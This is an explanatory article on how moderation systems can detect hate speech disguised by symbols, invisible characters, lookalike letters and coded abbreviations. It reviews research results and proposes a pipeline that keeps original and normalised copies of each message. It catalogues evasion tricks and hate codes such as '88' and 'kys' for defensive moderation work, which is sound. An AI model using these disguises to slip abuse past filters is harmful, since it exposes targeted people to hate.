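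Heavily disguised text is harder to restore. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* combined two to four kinds of disguise in each sentence and asked language models to recover harmless Korean sentences. It scored their output with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of characters the output shares with the original. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 41.8 with instructions alone and 52.6 after seeing five examples. Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on a sample of the sentences, so people could still recover most of the original text.

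Three smaller models trained on the task scored between 34 and 40 on reviews disguised by a program, but between 22 and 31 on 144 disguised reviews that real people had posted on sites such as Google Maps. Training still helped on the real reviews, but the scores on program-made disguises again overestimated how well the models handled real ones.

Ma and colleagues also tried prompting general models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an F1 of 16.0 out of 100 for restoring whole sentences, compared with 70.0 for their own method. A disguised sentence counted as a success only if the model restored every disguised character, changed nothing else and kept the same length, so a sensible paraphrase counted as a failure. That standard is reasonable for a corrector, because a paraphrase can change the detector's input, but the low score doesn't show that GPT-4o misinterpreted the insults.

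Some models may partly correct disguised words without a separate correction step. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given a word as single characters can often rebuild it internally. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, did this mostly in its early layers. This is only indirect evidence about coded spellings, because recognising a word with missing or changed letters is harder than rebuilding one from its own letters.

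### When the rewriting is correct

Even an accurate rewrite can cause a detector to miss harmful text. Jeon and colleagues ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 English, Vietnamese and Korean sentences in both their original and standard spellings. The standard spellings came from the datasets' annotations, so the result doesn't depend on an automatic corrector's accuracy.

The number of flagged sentences rose from 1,290 to 1,401, a net increase of 111. The result changed for 385 sentences, so 248 must have gained a flag and 137 must have lost one. Jeon and colleagues didn't check which of these decisions were right, so some of the flags gained or lost may have been false positives.

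Scoring only the rewritten text would miss the 137 lost flags, and scoring only the original would miss the 248 new ones. A system can instead score both versions and send sentences flagged in only one of them to a human moderator.

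## Models that learn coded spellings instead of correcting them

A detector that can interpret "stup*d" as written doesn't need a spelling corrector, so a bad correction can't hide the word from it. The detector has to learn what the string means from the surrounding words, the remaining letters, or both.

### Embeddings trained on the writers' own posts

Saleh and colleagues left misspellings uncorrected because many were intentional. They used Word2Vec, which learns how to represent a word from the words around it, and trained it without stemming on 1,041,576 tweets from white supremacist hashtags and from accounts that identified with or supported white supremacy. The trained model represented each of 117,083 words with 300 numbers.

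Their version of Word2Vec, called continuous bag of words, learns by guessing a missing word from the words within five places of it. Each word w has two lists of numbers, v_w for when it is a neighbour and u_w for when it is the missing word. The program averages the v lists of the neighbours to get h, then calculates

P(w | neighbours) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_x exp(u_x · h)

where the sum covers every word x in the table. The product u_w · h is large when the two lists point in similar directions. After each guess, the program adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable.

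Suppose some tweets contain "what a stupid idea" and others "what a stup*d idea". The neighbours are the same, so h is the same, and training pushes the u lists of both strings in the same direction. The v lists also become more alike, because both strings are used to predict "idea". After enough sentences, "stupid" and "stup*d" have similar numbers, although the program never compared their letters. An acronym such as "YWNRU" can get a useful embedding in the same way.

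But context gives only a rough idea of a word's meaning. "Clever" also fits into "what a ... idea", so its embedding may end up close to that of "stupid".

This process is much less effective for rare spellings. Every string's embedding starts as random numbers, and each occurrence adjusts them slightly. If "stup*d" occurs three times, it has at most 30 neighbours, many of them words like "the" and "you" that can appear next to almost anything, so its embedding remains mostly random. Gensim, the library that Saleh and colleagues used, leaves out words that occur fewer than five times by default. A spelling invented after the researchers collected the tweets has no embedding.

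Word2Vec also gives each string only one embedding, even if its meaning changes from sentence to sentence. In tweets from white supremacists, "88" may mostly be code for "Heil Hitler". A detector that applied an embedding learned from those tweets to ordinary posts could misinterpret "88" when it is somebody's year of birth.

Saleh and colleagues show that the choice of training text affects what an embedding captures. The words closest to "race" include "racing" and "winner" in GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news, but "ethnicity" and "racial" in their own embeddings. However, Saleh and colleagues list the closest words for only three terms, all correctly spelled, so these lists don't show whether any coded spelling ended up near the word it stands for.

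### Scores on white supremacist posts

Saleh and colleagues tested the embeddings by feeding them to a BiLSTM network and comparing the results with those for three ready-made sets of embeddings and for BERT. Their Twitter set contains 1,999 tweets. Their balanced set contains 4,588 messages from Twitter and Stormfront, half of them labelled as white supremacist hate speech. The table gives the F1 scores.

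| Model | Balanced set | Twitter set |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from white supremacist tweets | 0.749 | 0.631 |
| GloVe Twitter | 0.745 | 0.706 |
| GloVe, from Wikipedia and news | 0.743 | 0.705 |
| Word2Vec, from Google News | 0.703 | 0.594 |
| BERT-base | 0.790 | 0.751 |

On the balanced set, the new embeddings beat GloVe Twitter by only five messages. Going by the reported rates, both detectors found 343 of the 459 hateful test messages, but the new embeddings wrongly flagged 114 harmless messages and GloVe Twitter 119. BERT-base found 349 and wrongly flagged 76. Most of BERT's advantage therefore came from flagging fewer harmless messages, which has little to do with recognising disguised hate.

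On the Twitter set, the new embeddings did much worse than GloVe Twitter, even though their training text included the test tweets, without the labels. Saleh and colleagues had drawn the labelled tweets from the same million tweets they used to train the embeddings. They attribute the result to GloVe Twitter's much larger training set of two billion tweets. Its vocabulary of 1.2 million words probably includes many common misspellings.

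The scores on the Twitter set are all unimpressive. Of the 1,999 tweets, 1,100 are labelled white supremacist, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 0.71. All four sets of embeddings scored below that, and BERT-base scored only slightly above it.

The labels are also unreliable. Three annotators judged each tweet and the majority vote set the label, but their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11. They disagreed most often about whether a tweet was neutral or implicitly white supremacist. With labels this inconsistent, the scores are weak evidence about which detector is better.

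Saleh and colleagues never ran the same model on corrected or stemmed text, so their study gives a reason for leaving misspellings alone but doesn't test whether doing so helps. They also mention "standard" noise removal without listing the steps. If those steps deleted symbols, the asterisks in masked words never reached the embeddings.

### Letters and sounds

A model that breaks words into smaller pieces can handle a spelling it has never seen. fastText does this with character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. "Stupid" and "stup*d" share the three-character runs "<st", "stu" and "tup", where "<" marks the start of the word. fastText normally also uses runs of four, five and six characters, which adds "<stu", "stup" and "<stup", so the two spellings share six of the 18 pieces in each.

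Short words have fewer pieces to share. With three-character runs, "hate" and "h@te" have only "te>" in common, and "white" and "minute" contain it too. The method works even less well for number codes, since "88" shares "88>" with "1988" and nothing with "Heil Hitler". Character n-grams help mainly when a writer has altered a few letters of a longer word. For acronyms and number codes, the model still depends on context.

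Sometimes a word's letters are misleading, and only the rest of the sentence can show what was meant. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) gives the example of "duck", which can be an ordinary word or a disguised swear word. It describes a network that learns to predict the original word from the altered word's letters and the rest of the sentence. The designers have to decide in advance which kinds of alteration to train it on.

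*SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) combines a word's letters and sounds with its context. The program first picks the word that seems to matter most, usually the one with the strongest sentiment. If no word stands out, it looks for one that differs by at most two characters from an entry in a list of hate words, and if that fails, it picks a word at random. It represents the chosen word by its letters and its pronunciation, which it predicts if the word isn't in a pronouncing dictionary. "Krazy" and "crazy" should therefore have similar representations. Two further networks process the text before and after the chosen word, using BERT or fastText embeddings.

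Mou and colleagues imitated disguised words by swapping, deleting or replacing characters in one word of each altered test message, hateful or legitimate. They compared SWE2 with the best of seven other detectors. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and legitimate messages.

| Share of test messages altered | SWE2 with BERT | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.953 | 0.927 |
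| 50% | 0.934 | 0.887 |
| 100% | 0.902 | 0.783 |

Adding a spelling corrector generally helped the other detector, but not reliably. In one message, the corrector changed a misspelling of "bring" to "brain".

SWE2 was clearly more robust, but the letters and sounds explain only a small part of this. Mou and colleagues also tested a version that used only the text around the chosen word. With half of the messages altered, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 96.6% for the full model, so most of the information evidently came from the surrounding words.

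Those words may have been unusually informative in this data. Mou and colleagues selected 72,457 of their 83,515 legitimate messages by excluding tweets with listed hate words or negative sentiment. A detector could do well on such data by separating angry tweets from pleasant ones. On a real platform, it would also have to handle angry posts that break no rules.

SWE2 also removes punctuation before it analyses a message. If that step ran on the altered messages, the model would have received "tr@sh", one of the paper's examples, as "trsh".

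### How a disguise breaks a word into tokens

Depending on its vocabulary, a model that reads subword tokens may have a single token for "stupid" but split "stup*d" into "st", "up", "*" and "d". None of these pieces is insulting by itself, and "up" has an unrelated meaning.

A model can fail to put a split word back together even when every letter is correct. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words in two and gave the pieces to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the split word and the intact word, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" next, apparently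 because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

Busigin and Pinter located the process by copying parts of the model's internal state from a successful run into a failed one. In an early layer, the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, sends a weak signal from the word's first piece to its last. A second part of the same layer then combines this signal with the last piece to form the word. Copying only that layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful runs. They found the same two stages in 12 models.

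When a coded spelling changes or removes letters, the rest of the sentence can help identify the word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that some neurons in the early and late layers help repair typos using nearby text, while neurons in the middle layers use the wider context.

Larger models generally handle broken words better. When *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* split easy science questions into single characters, accuracy fell by 24.5 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 2.3 for one with 7 billion. The models rebuilt words from the characters, and removing these words from the early layers made the answers much worse, so the models were using them.

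A model may recover a word without detecting whether someone altered it. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B could repeat more than 90% of correctly spelled words that the researchers had split in unusual ways. But when given one of these split words and a real misspelling, it did no better than chance at picking the misspelled one. This matters for detectors that treat the altered spelling itself as evidence.

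Altered spellings more easily cause errors in the smaller models common in hate speech research. Abusaqer altered 3,000 tweets in several ways and found that random character changes reduced RoBERTa's performance most, while replacing words with slang made little difference. Training on altered text doesn't fully solve the problem. The Polish safety classifier described in *Baszta* (2026) was trained on data that included leetspeak, yet leetspeak still lowered its macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.415. Reversing the substitutions before classification raised the score to 0.471, but the researchers had made the substitutions themselves and knew what to reverse.

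### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, doesn't depend on a fixed list of word pieces. "Stupid" and "stup*d" each take six bytes and differ in only one. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a toxicity detector of this kind. It uses Charformer, a design that learns during training how to group characters. At each position i, the model considers blocks of one to four bytes and combines them as

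X̂_i = Σ_b P_{b,i} × X_{b,i}

where X_{b,i} represents the block of length b at that position and P_{b,i} is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model learns how to set them. It can therefore give more weight to short blocks where longer ones are uninformative.

An earlier paper, *Charformer* (2021), found that character-level models beat a subword model on two collections of toxic comments. Lees and colleagues tested disguised text directly by replacing letters in English comments with lookalikes, at rates from 0% to 50%. Every model got worse as the rate increased, but the byte model beat the subword models at every rate above zero.

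They then trained two models further on comments in which 30% of the letters were altered. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The byte model returned to its original level of 86.0%. The other, a subword model, reached 84.5%, still 2.1 points below its score on unaltered text.

This test spread the changes evenly over all words, whereas people who disguise an insult usually leave most of the sentence alone. On unaltered English comments, a subword model built for the task did slightly better than the best byte model, with an AUC of 98.2% compared with 97.7%. Jigsaw began using the larger byte model in December 2021, but only for ten newly added languages, while English stayed on the existing system.

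### Large language models and scrambled text

Large language models can understand text that would defeat most older detectors, but their ability varies widely. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible character in a set of school maths problems, which breaks every word into single letters with noise between them. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

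| Model | Original text | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B's main difficulty was ignoring the extra characters. Broken tokens alone don't explain the failures, because the model still solved 88.3% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues split them into single characters without adding noise.

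Zhuo and colleagues considered two ways models might do this. One is to write out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With its thinking mode off and one inserted character, Qwen3-30B attempted this in 67.3% of its responses. It solved 49.6% of the problems it tried to rewrite and 33% of the others, but this difference could mean only that some problems were easier both to rewrite and to solve. Changing the prompt gave better evidence. Telling the model to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it an example of a rewritten problem raised it to 78.8%.

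A model might also filter out the noise internally as it processes the text. Zhuo and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation for how models recover the words, though they haven't worked out the full mechanism. The models wrote the restored text in ordinary tokens instead of copying it letter by letter, and some of the attention heads examined focused mainly on the real characters. Accuracy also fell when the researchers put irrelevant background text before a problem and scrambled both, whereas a fixed rule such as "skip every second character" would work equally well on long and short texts.

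If these results carry over to moderation, a detector might do better if it wrote out the intended text before giving its verdict, which a model that outputs only a label cannot do. But the experiment covered only maths and coding, and it only inserted characters, so it kept every original letter, whereas "stup*d" is missing one letter and "YWNRU" is missing most of them.

### Understanding a disguise and classifying the message

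A model usually has to interpret a maths problem correctly to solve it, but interpreting every word of a message correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying the message correctly.

Fillies and colleagues replaced words with emojis in Covid-19 misinformation. GPT-4o-mini could no longer restore most of the replaced words after about 1.5 replacements per sentence, but it kept flagging most of the sentences until there were about 3.8. The remaining words may have given the message away. Fillies and colleagues also suggest that models can flag an unusual pattern without recovering its meaning. They did not test hate speech detection, where this could lead a model to flag someone who writes "suic1de" when asking for help.

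Models can also recognise hateful words but misjudge how the writer is using them. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences sorted by type. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

| Type of sentence | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with leetspeak | 5.9% | 27.0% | 22.2% |
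| Hateful, with added spaces | 7.8% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Harmless, quoting hate speech to oppose it | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| Harmless, referring to hate speech to oppose it | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |

Llama-3 missed few disguised hateful sentences, but it also flagged nearly all the sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it, and 71% of those in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their own group. Some of its success with leetspeak may therefore come from a tendency to flag anything that looks hateful, though it wrongly flagged only 8% of neutral sentences that mentioned a group. Restoring disguised slurs would not have fixed these mistakes, because the model also needs to distinguish attacks from objections to them.

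Work from 2026 suggests that language models often moderate better than older tools, particularly for slang. On Weibo posts about otome games, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.45 for Perspective and 0.18 for OpenAI's moderation tool. Detectors based on prompted language models did much better, especially when the model's main training language matched the platform's. Perspective and OpenAI's tool weren't designed for this community, so the comparison is better evidence about unfamiliar slang than about disguised slurs.

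The wording of the prompt also affects how well models detect hate speech and coded language. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces a single verdict question with a checklist of questions about the message. On one hate speech collection, this raised the AUC of several models by 0.15 to 0.19. It helped models with at least three billion parameters on every collection tested, but had mixed results with a smaller model. When Firoozfar and colleagues added their classification of coded language to the prompt, all three language models they tested found coded expressions more accurately. Their test measured whether the models noticed coded language, which may be harmless, and not whether they recognised hate.

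*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that most systems did well on direct threats and openly used slurs but differed more on disguised hate. It also warns that further training can make a model worse at detecting disguised hate if the new examples contain too little of it. Many of the models in these studies are small or outdated, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

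Even a strong model may not recognise a code that appeared after its training ended. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), which deals with newly coined Chinese terms, points out that moderation systems need up-to-date knowledge but that frequent retraining is impractical. Its method therefore lets a language model search for information about an unfamiliar term. Searching should work best for terms that people have already discussed publicly. A search for an abbreviation used on only a few forums may find nothing useful, and the model would then have to rely on the rest of the message.

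## Designing a pipeline that keeps the original text

A spelling corrector recovers some coded spellings but corrupts others, while some models can interpret the original spelling. A pipeline can use both approaches by keeping three versions of each message: the stored original, which no step changes; a light copy without invisible characters; and a normalised copy that also has disguised words restored. The detector takes the light and normalised copies as input. The evidence for this design comes from tests of its separate parts.

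### Store the original first

The program should save each message exactly as it arrived, because no later step can recover information that cleaning has removed. If an engineer discovers that the corrector has been changing "kys" to "keys", they can fix the rule and run the original version of every affected message again. Moderators and people who appeal a removal also need to see what the writer typed.

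The main objection to keeping the original text is privacy, since platforms may have good reasons, or a legal duty, not to keep people's messages for long. They can set one deletion date for all three versions, because deleting only the original would leave them with the least reliable version.

A database or software library may change the text before the program saves it, without anyone noticing. An engineer can check for this by sending a test message that contains capitals, triple parentheses, an "@" inside a word and an invisible character, then comparing the saved text with the input character by character.

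Every detector needs the original text, but some discard part of it when they read it. A word-count model built with CountVectorizer needs settings that keep capitals and symbols, because the defaults remove both. "Uncased" versions of BERT lower-case both the original and the cleaned copy. A large language model usually receives the text as typed.

### Delete only what readers can't see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width. A word with one of these between its letters looks normal to a reader but is a different string to a program. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) describe a program in *Adversarial Text Normalization* that reverses this and several other changes before a detector reads the text. They altered 4,120 test messages in various ways and gave them to five hate speech detectors based on RoBERTa. The table shows the detectors'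 average scores out of 100.

| Change to the messages | Without the normaliser | With the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters inserted | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Lookalike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inserted into words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Spaces inserted into words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard lookalikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
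| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Removing the invisible characters fully restored the detectors' performance, and the normaliser did no harm to unaltered English. Some models don't need this step. In a separate test of whether models could tell if one statement follows from another, invisible characters cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 35.5% but left BERT's at 53.8%, probably because BERT's usual tokeniser discards them. Zhuo and colleagues' maths experiment showed that large language models also differ in how invisible characters affect them.

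Some invisible characters change how the text around them looks. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example in which adding one changes a word's meaning from "names of" to "a letter". Some words in Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters to display correctly. A program that deleted them everywhere would damage harmless messages in these languages, and tests in English would not reveal the problem. The standard describes where these characters have a purpose, so the program can keep them there and delete them elsewhere.

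### Treat lookalike letters as evidence

Unicode's normalisation forms replace different encodings of a character with one standard encoding. One of these forms, NFC, is safe enough for the light copy because it merges only encodings that should always look the same, such as "Ç" stored as one character or as a "C" plus a cedilla.

The NFKC form also replaces decorative, full-width and joined letters with plain ones, which helps a detector recognise words in unusual fonts. But it turns "i⁹" into "i9" and "¼" into "1/4", and removes differences between letter shapes in Arabic and Japanese. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, so it belongs only in the normalised copy. Neither form changes the basic characters on an English keyboard, so "h@te" stays "h@te".

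NFC and NFKC also leave the Cyrillic "а" alone, because it is a different letter from the Latin "a", though the two look identical. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such confusable characters, which has about 6,565 entries according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Two strings written from left to right are confusable if they reduce to the same "skeleton". To produce a skeleton, a program separates accents from letters, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its listed lookalike, and separates any accents again.

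The Unicode Consortium says skeletons should not replace the text. Its table changes the digit "1" to a lower-case "l", so "suic1de" would become "suiclde" and the number code "14" would become "l4". A safer method is to compute a skeleton for each insult on a list and compare it with the skeleton of each word in a message. If two match, the program replaces the word with the listed insult in the normalised copy. Otherwise it leaves the word unchanged.

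This comparison can still flag legitimate words. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", and so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that there could be many such matches. Restricting the comparison to words that mix alphabets, or to Cyrillic words in otherwise Latin text, avoids most of these errors. Counting the changes separately for each language shows whether the rule is causing problems in one of them.

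The order of the steps matters because NFKC and the confusables table give different results for 31 characters. The table can also change between versions of Unicode, which is another reason to keep the original and to record the version used.

A word-count model needs lookalike characters converted back to ordinary letters, but transformers vary in how much they need this. In Bitton and colleagues' test of whether one statement follows from another, decorative fonts reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 40.0%, but reduced the accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, only from 63.0% to 62.3%. A large language model may recognise the letters without the conversion, so a designer should test the model before adding that step.

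### Repair words in a separate copy

In the normalised copy, the program can also turn symbols back into letters, shorten repeated letters and rejoin words that the writer split. It should correct a spelling only when a listed word clearly fits the context. If the program makes a mistake, the light copy still contains what the writer typed.

Spelling correctors often make mistakes. *NoisyHate* tested four of them on words altered in ways that people had used online. A Google search tool restored the most words overall, 75.5%, but only 32.2% of those in which a special character replaced a letter. The Python tool pyspellchecker restored 80.9% of these, but only 48.0% of words with missing letters. A pipeline could therefore choose a corrector according to the type of disguise. But pyspellchecker always offers its best guess, which helps in a test where every sentence contains an altered word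 but leads it to miscorrect surnames and slang in ordinary text.

Bitton and colleagues use patterns instead of a general word list to decode masked insults. The first and last letters must match those of a listed word, and punctuation may replace any of the letters between them. This reliably turns "stup*d" into "stupid", but when more letters are hidden, the result is a guess, since "h**e" could be "hate", "hope" or "home".

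Tests of the Polish safety classifier *Baszta* suggest how much such repairs can help. Its developers altered test messages in six ways, which reduced the average macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405. Repairing the text before classification raised it to 0.473, with the largest gain on repeated characters, from 0.296 to 0.476. The developers didn't restore missing accents, because doing so requires guesswork and the score fell by only 0.01 without them. The test didn't include writers who adapt to the repairs.

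Bitton and colleagues tested their normaliser against people trying to beat it. Security specialists wrote 98 hateful messages, first from their general knowledge of disguises and then with access to the normaliser's code. The normaliser raised the detectors' average score only from 39.5 to 41.3, largely because many messages used keyboard lookalikes and misspellings that it doesn't repair.

Other languages may need different repairs first. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, a detector misclassified 27% of messages with sound-based respellings, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis. For Korean, restoring the spacing and removing inserted symbols might therefore help more than correcting respelled words.

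The cost of a second copy depends mostly on the detector. Scoring both copies adds almost nothing to the bill with a word-count model but can double it with a large language model. Since most messages contain no disguise, the program can score the normalised copy only when it differs from the light copy. Bitton and colleagues' normaliser processed about 77 messages a second on one server, so normalising a million would take about 3.6 hours.

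### Keep a record of every change

The normalised copy shows the intended word but not that somebody disguised it. A change record keeps evidence of the disguise by listing each original string, its replacement and the rule applied. The program can use these entries to calculate features for the detector, such as counts of symbols inside words, invisible characters removed and letters restored, and whether any word mixes alphabets.

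Under the Unicode standard, a word is mixed if no single writing system includes all its characters, as when "circle" contains both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "Circ1e" doesn't count as mixed because digits belong to every writing system, so a digit inside a word needs its own feature. A word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes doesn't count as mixed either. Some mixtures are innocent, such as "Toys-Я-Us". Ordinary Japanese text also uses several kinds of characters, and the standard makes allowances for this.

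A model can also learn to find disguises that no rule describes. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) creates training data with a program that disguises words in more than 20 languages and marks the ones it altered. A model trained on such data may recognize the program's disguises better than those real writers use.

The main risk of these features is that the detector learns to treat any disguised spelling as a sign of hate, even "suic1de" in a request for help. Comparing the detector's scores for harmless messages with and without disguised spellings would reveal the problem, and adding harmless disguised messages to the training data could reduce it. No single feature in the change record should be enough to flag a message.

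In a word-count model, each feature is another column. A fine-tuned transformer can receive the features as extra numbers in its last layer or as markers in the text, but it needs further training to use them. For a large language model, the prompt can include a note that the writer replaced a letter with a symbol. This requires no training, but its effect is hard to predict without testing.

### Protect codes and abbreviations

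Before repairing a message, the program should check it against a list of strings to leave alone. The list might include "88", "YWNRU", "KKK", "kys" and the harmless "nsw". The list is there to prevent bad corrections, so a string on it isn't necessarily hateful. The program should match whole strings only, or it will find "88" in "1988", and it should match capitals where they matter, as in "US". *Baszta* also protects web addresses, email addresses and numbers from its repairs.

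A list of protected terms matters most for short strings, but no list is complete, and someone has to keep it current. In a collection of 16,914 tweets studied by Mansur and colleagues, pyspellchecker didn't recognise 11,417 different words, or 47% of the vocabulary. Many of these will never be on a protected list, so the safest default is to leave short unknown strings unchanged.

An engineer can easily find missing entries by sorting the replacements in the change record by frequency. If "kys" has become "keys" 300 times, the error will be near the top.

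In a word-count model, each protected string should keep its own column even if it falls below the usual frequency cut-off. A fine-tuned transformer needs labelled examples to learn what the string means. For a large language model, the program can add possible meanings to the prompt, much as Jeon and colleagues gave their model standard spellings as hints. The prompt should include every common meaning of an ambiguous code, so that the model can still interpret "88" as a year of birth.

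### Use the same steps in training and in use

New messages should be processed the same way as the text used to train the detector. If an engineer adds stemming after training, the detector will receive "white" in place of "whites" and apply the wrong weight. The simplest protection is to process training text and new messages with the same program and save its version number with the detector. A mismatch typically shows up as good test results followed by poor performance on live messages, or as a sudden rise in unknown strings after an update.

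Retraining after every change, however, slows the response to a new disguise. Bitton and colleagues avoided this delay by placing their normaliser in front of existing detectors. This worked because the normaliser restored altered text to the kind those detectors had been trained on and hardly changed their scores on unaltered messages. A designer can add a repair that meets both conditions without waiting to retrain, but should retrain the detector after any change that affects ordinary text. Bitton and colleagues also recommend retraining for disguises that change the wording, which their rules can't reverse.

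This rule is strictest for word-count models, whose columns come from the cleaned training text. A fine-tuned transformer can train on both copies of each message, but both copies must then be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the detector will be tested on messages nearly identical to ones it was trained on. A large language model may need no training, but the designer should still prepare its prompt examples and the messages used to choose its threshold in the same way as incoming text.

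### Combine the two copies

One way to combine the copies is to give both, along with the change record, to a single model. The model might learn to rely on the light copy when the only change was a doubtful spelling correction. In the detector built by Mou and colleagues, adding features for a word's letters and sounds to those for its context raised macro F1 by 0.030 on unaltered messages but by only 0.011 when half of them were altered, so extra features may help less when writers disguise words. Training a combined model also requires enough disguised messages, both hateful and harmless.

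Another way is to score each copy separately and use the higher score. This works with any detector, needs no new training and catches hate that is visible in only one copy. But a false alarm from either copy is enough to flag a message.

The program can also send a message to a human moderator when the scores disagree. This idea comes from image recognition, where *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares a model's output for an image with its output for a simplified version and treats a large difference as a sign of tampering. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), warns that using only the simplified version could give attackers new opportunities. The same argument applies to a detector that reads only normalised text.

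*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies a similar test to text. It replaces rare words with more common ones and flags the message as altered if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

Here X is the original text, X′ is the changed text and f(X)_y is the model's confidence in y, the label it gave the original. A higher threshold γ causes fewer false alarms but misses more altered messages. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) found that this check worked poorly against attackers who knew about it. The scores can also agree when a message is disguised, because both will be low if neither copy reveals the disguise.

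### What the higher score costs

A rule that catches more hate can be a bad basis for removing messages. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5,000 of 1,000,000 messages are hateful. A detector that reads one copy of each message catches 70% of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Scoring two copies and using the higher score catches 80% but wrongly flags 2%. The second method therefore catches 500 more hateful messages and wrongly flags 9,950 more of the others.

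| | One copy | Higher of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages caught | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,950 | 19,900 |
| All messages flagged | 13,450 | 23,900 |
| Precision | 26% | 17% |

At these thresholds, neither system is accurate enough to remove every flagged message automatically. About three out of four removals would be mistakes with one copy, and five out of six with two.

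Human review is more realistic, but it takes time. At 30 seconds a message, moderators would need about 112 hours for one copy and 199 hours for two. In the extra 87 hours, they would find 500 more hateful messages, or about one every ten minutes. That may be worthwhile for threats but not for mild insults.

If 1% of harmless messages are wrongly flagged in each copy, the combined rate is 2% only if no harmless message is flagged in both. In practice, the same message would often be wrongly flagged in both, because many messages are identical in the two copies. If 0.6% of harmless messages were flagged in both, the combined rate would be 1.4% and precision would rise to 22%. Suppose 70% of hateful messages are also caught in each copy. Then 3,000 hateful and 5,970 harmless messages would be flagged in both copies, so even removing only those messages would be wrong two times out of three.

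A designer should also compare the higher-score rule with the simpler option of lowering the threshold for one copy until it wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. That would also catch more hate, so the second copy is worth adding only if the higher-score rule catches more than the lower threshold does.

Test sets usually hide the problem because so much of their text is harmful. *Baszta* quotes precision figures of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three safety classifiers on real Polish user traffic. The classifier with 31.6% precision did best of four systems on a test set where 43.7% of messages were harmful.

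### Two messages through the pipeline

The table follows a disguised message and an innocent typing error through the pipeline. The scores are invented, and the detector flags any score above 0.80.

| Stage | Disguised message | Typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Stored original | "We h@te you, kys" | "We love hte beach" |
| Light copy | "We h@te you, kys" | "We love hte beach" |
| Protected strings | "kys" | None |
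| Normalised copy | "We hate you, kys" | "We love the beach" |
| Change record | One symbol inside a word, one letter restored | Two neighbouring letters swapped |
| Score of the light copy | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Score of the normalised copy | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Result | Human review | No action |

In the disguised message, the program restores the "a" before any step deletes symbols, and the protected list stops the spelling corrector from changing "kys" to "keys". Only the normalised copy scores above 0.80, so the message goes to a moderator, who sees the original with the altered word highlighted.

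The typing error "hte" contains no symbol, so the spelling corrector has to choose between "the" and "hate", and the context favours "the". A pipeline that deleted symbols first would also have turned "h@te" into "hte", so the corrector would have received the same string in both messages.

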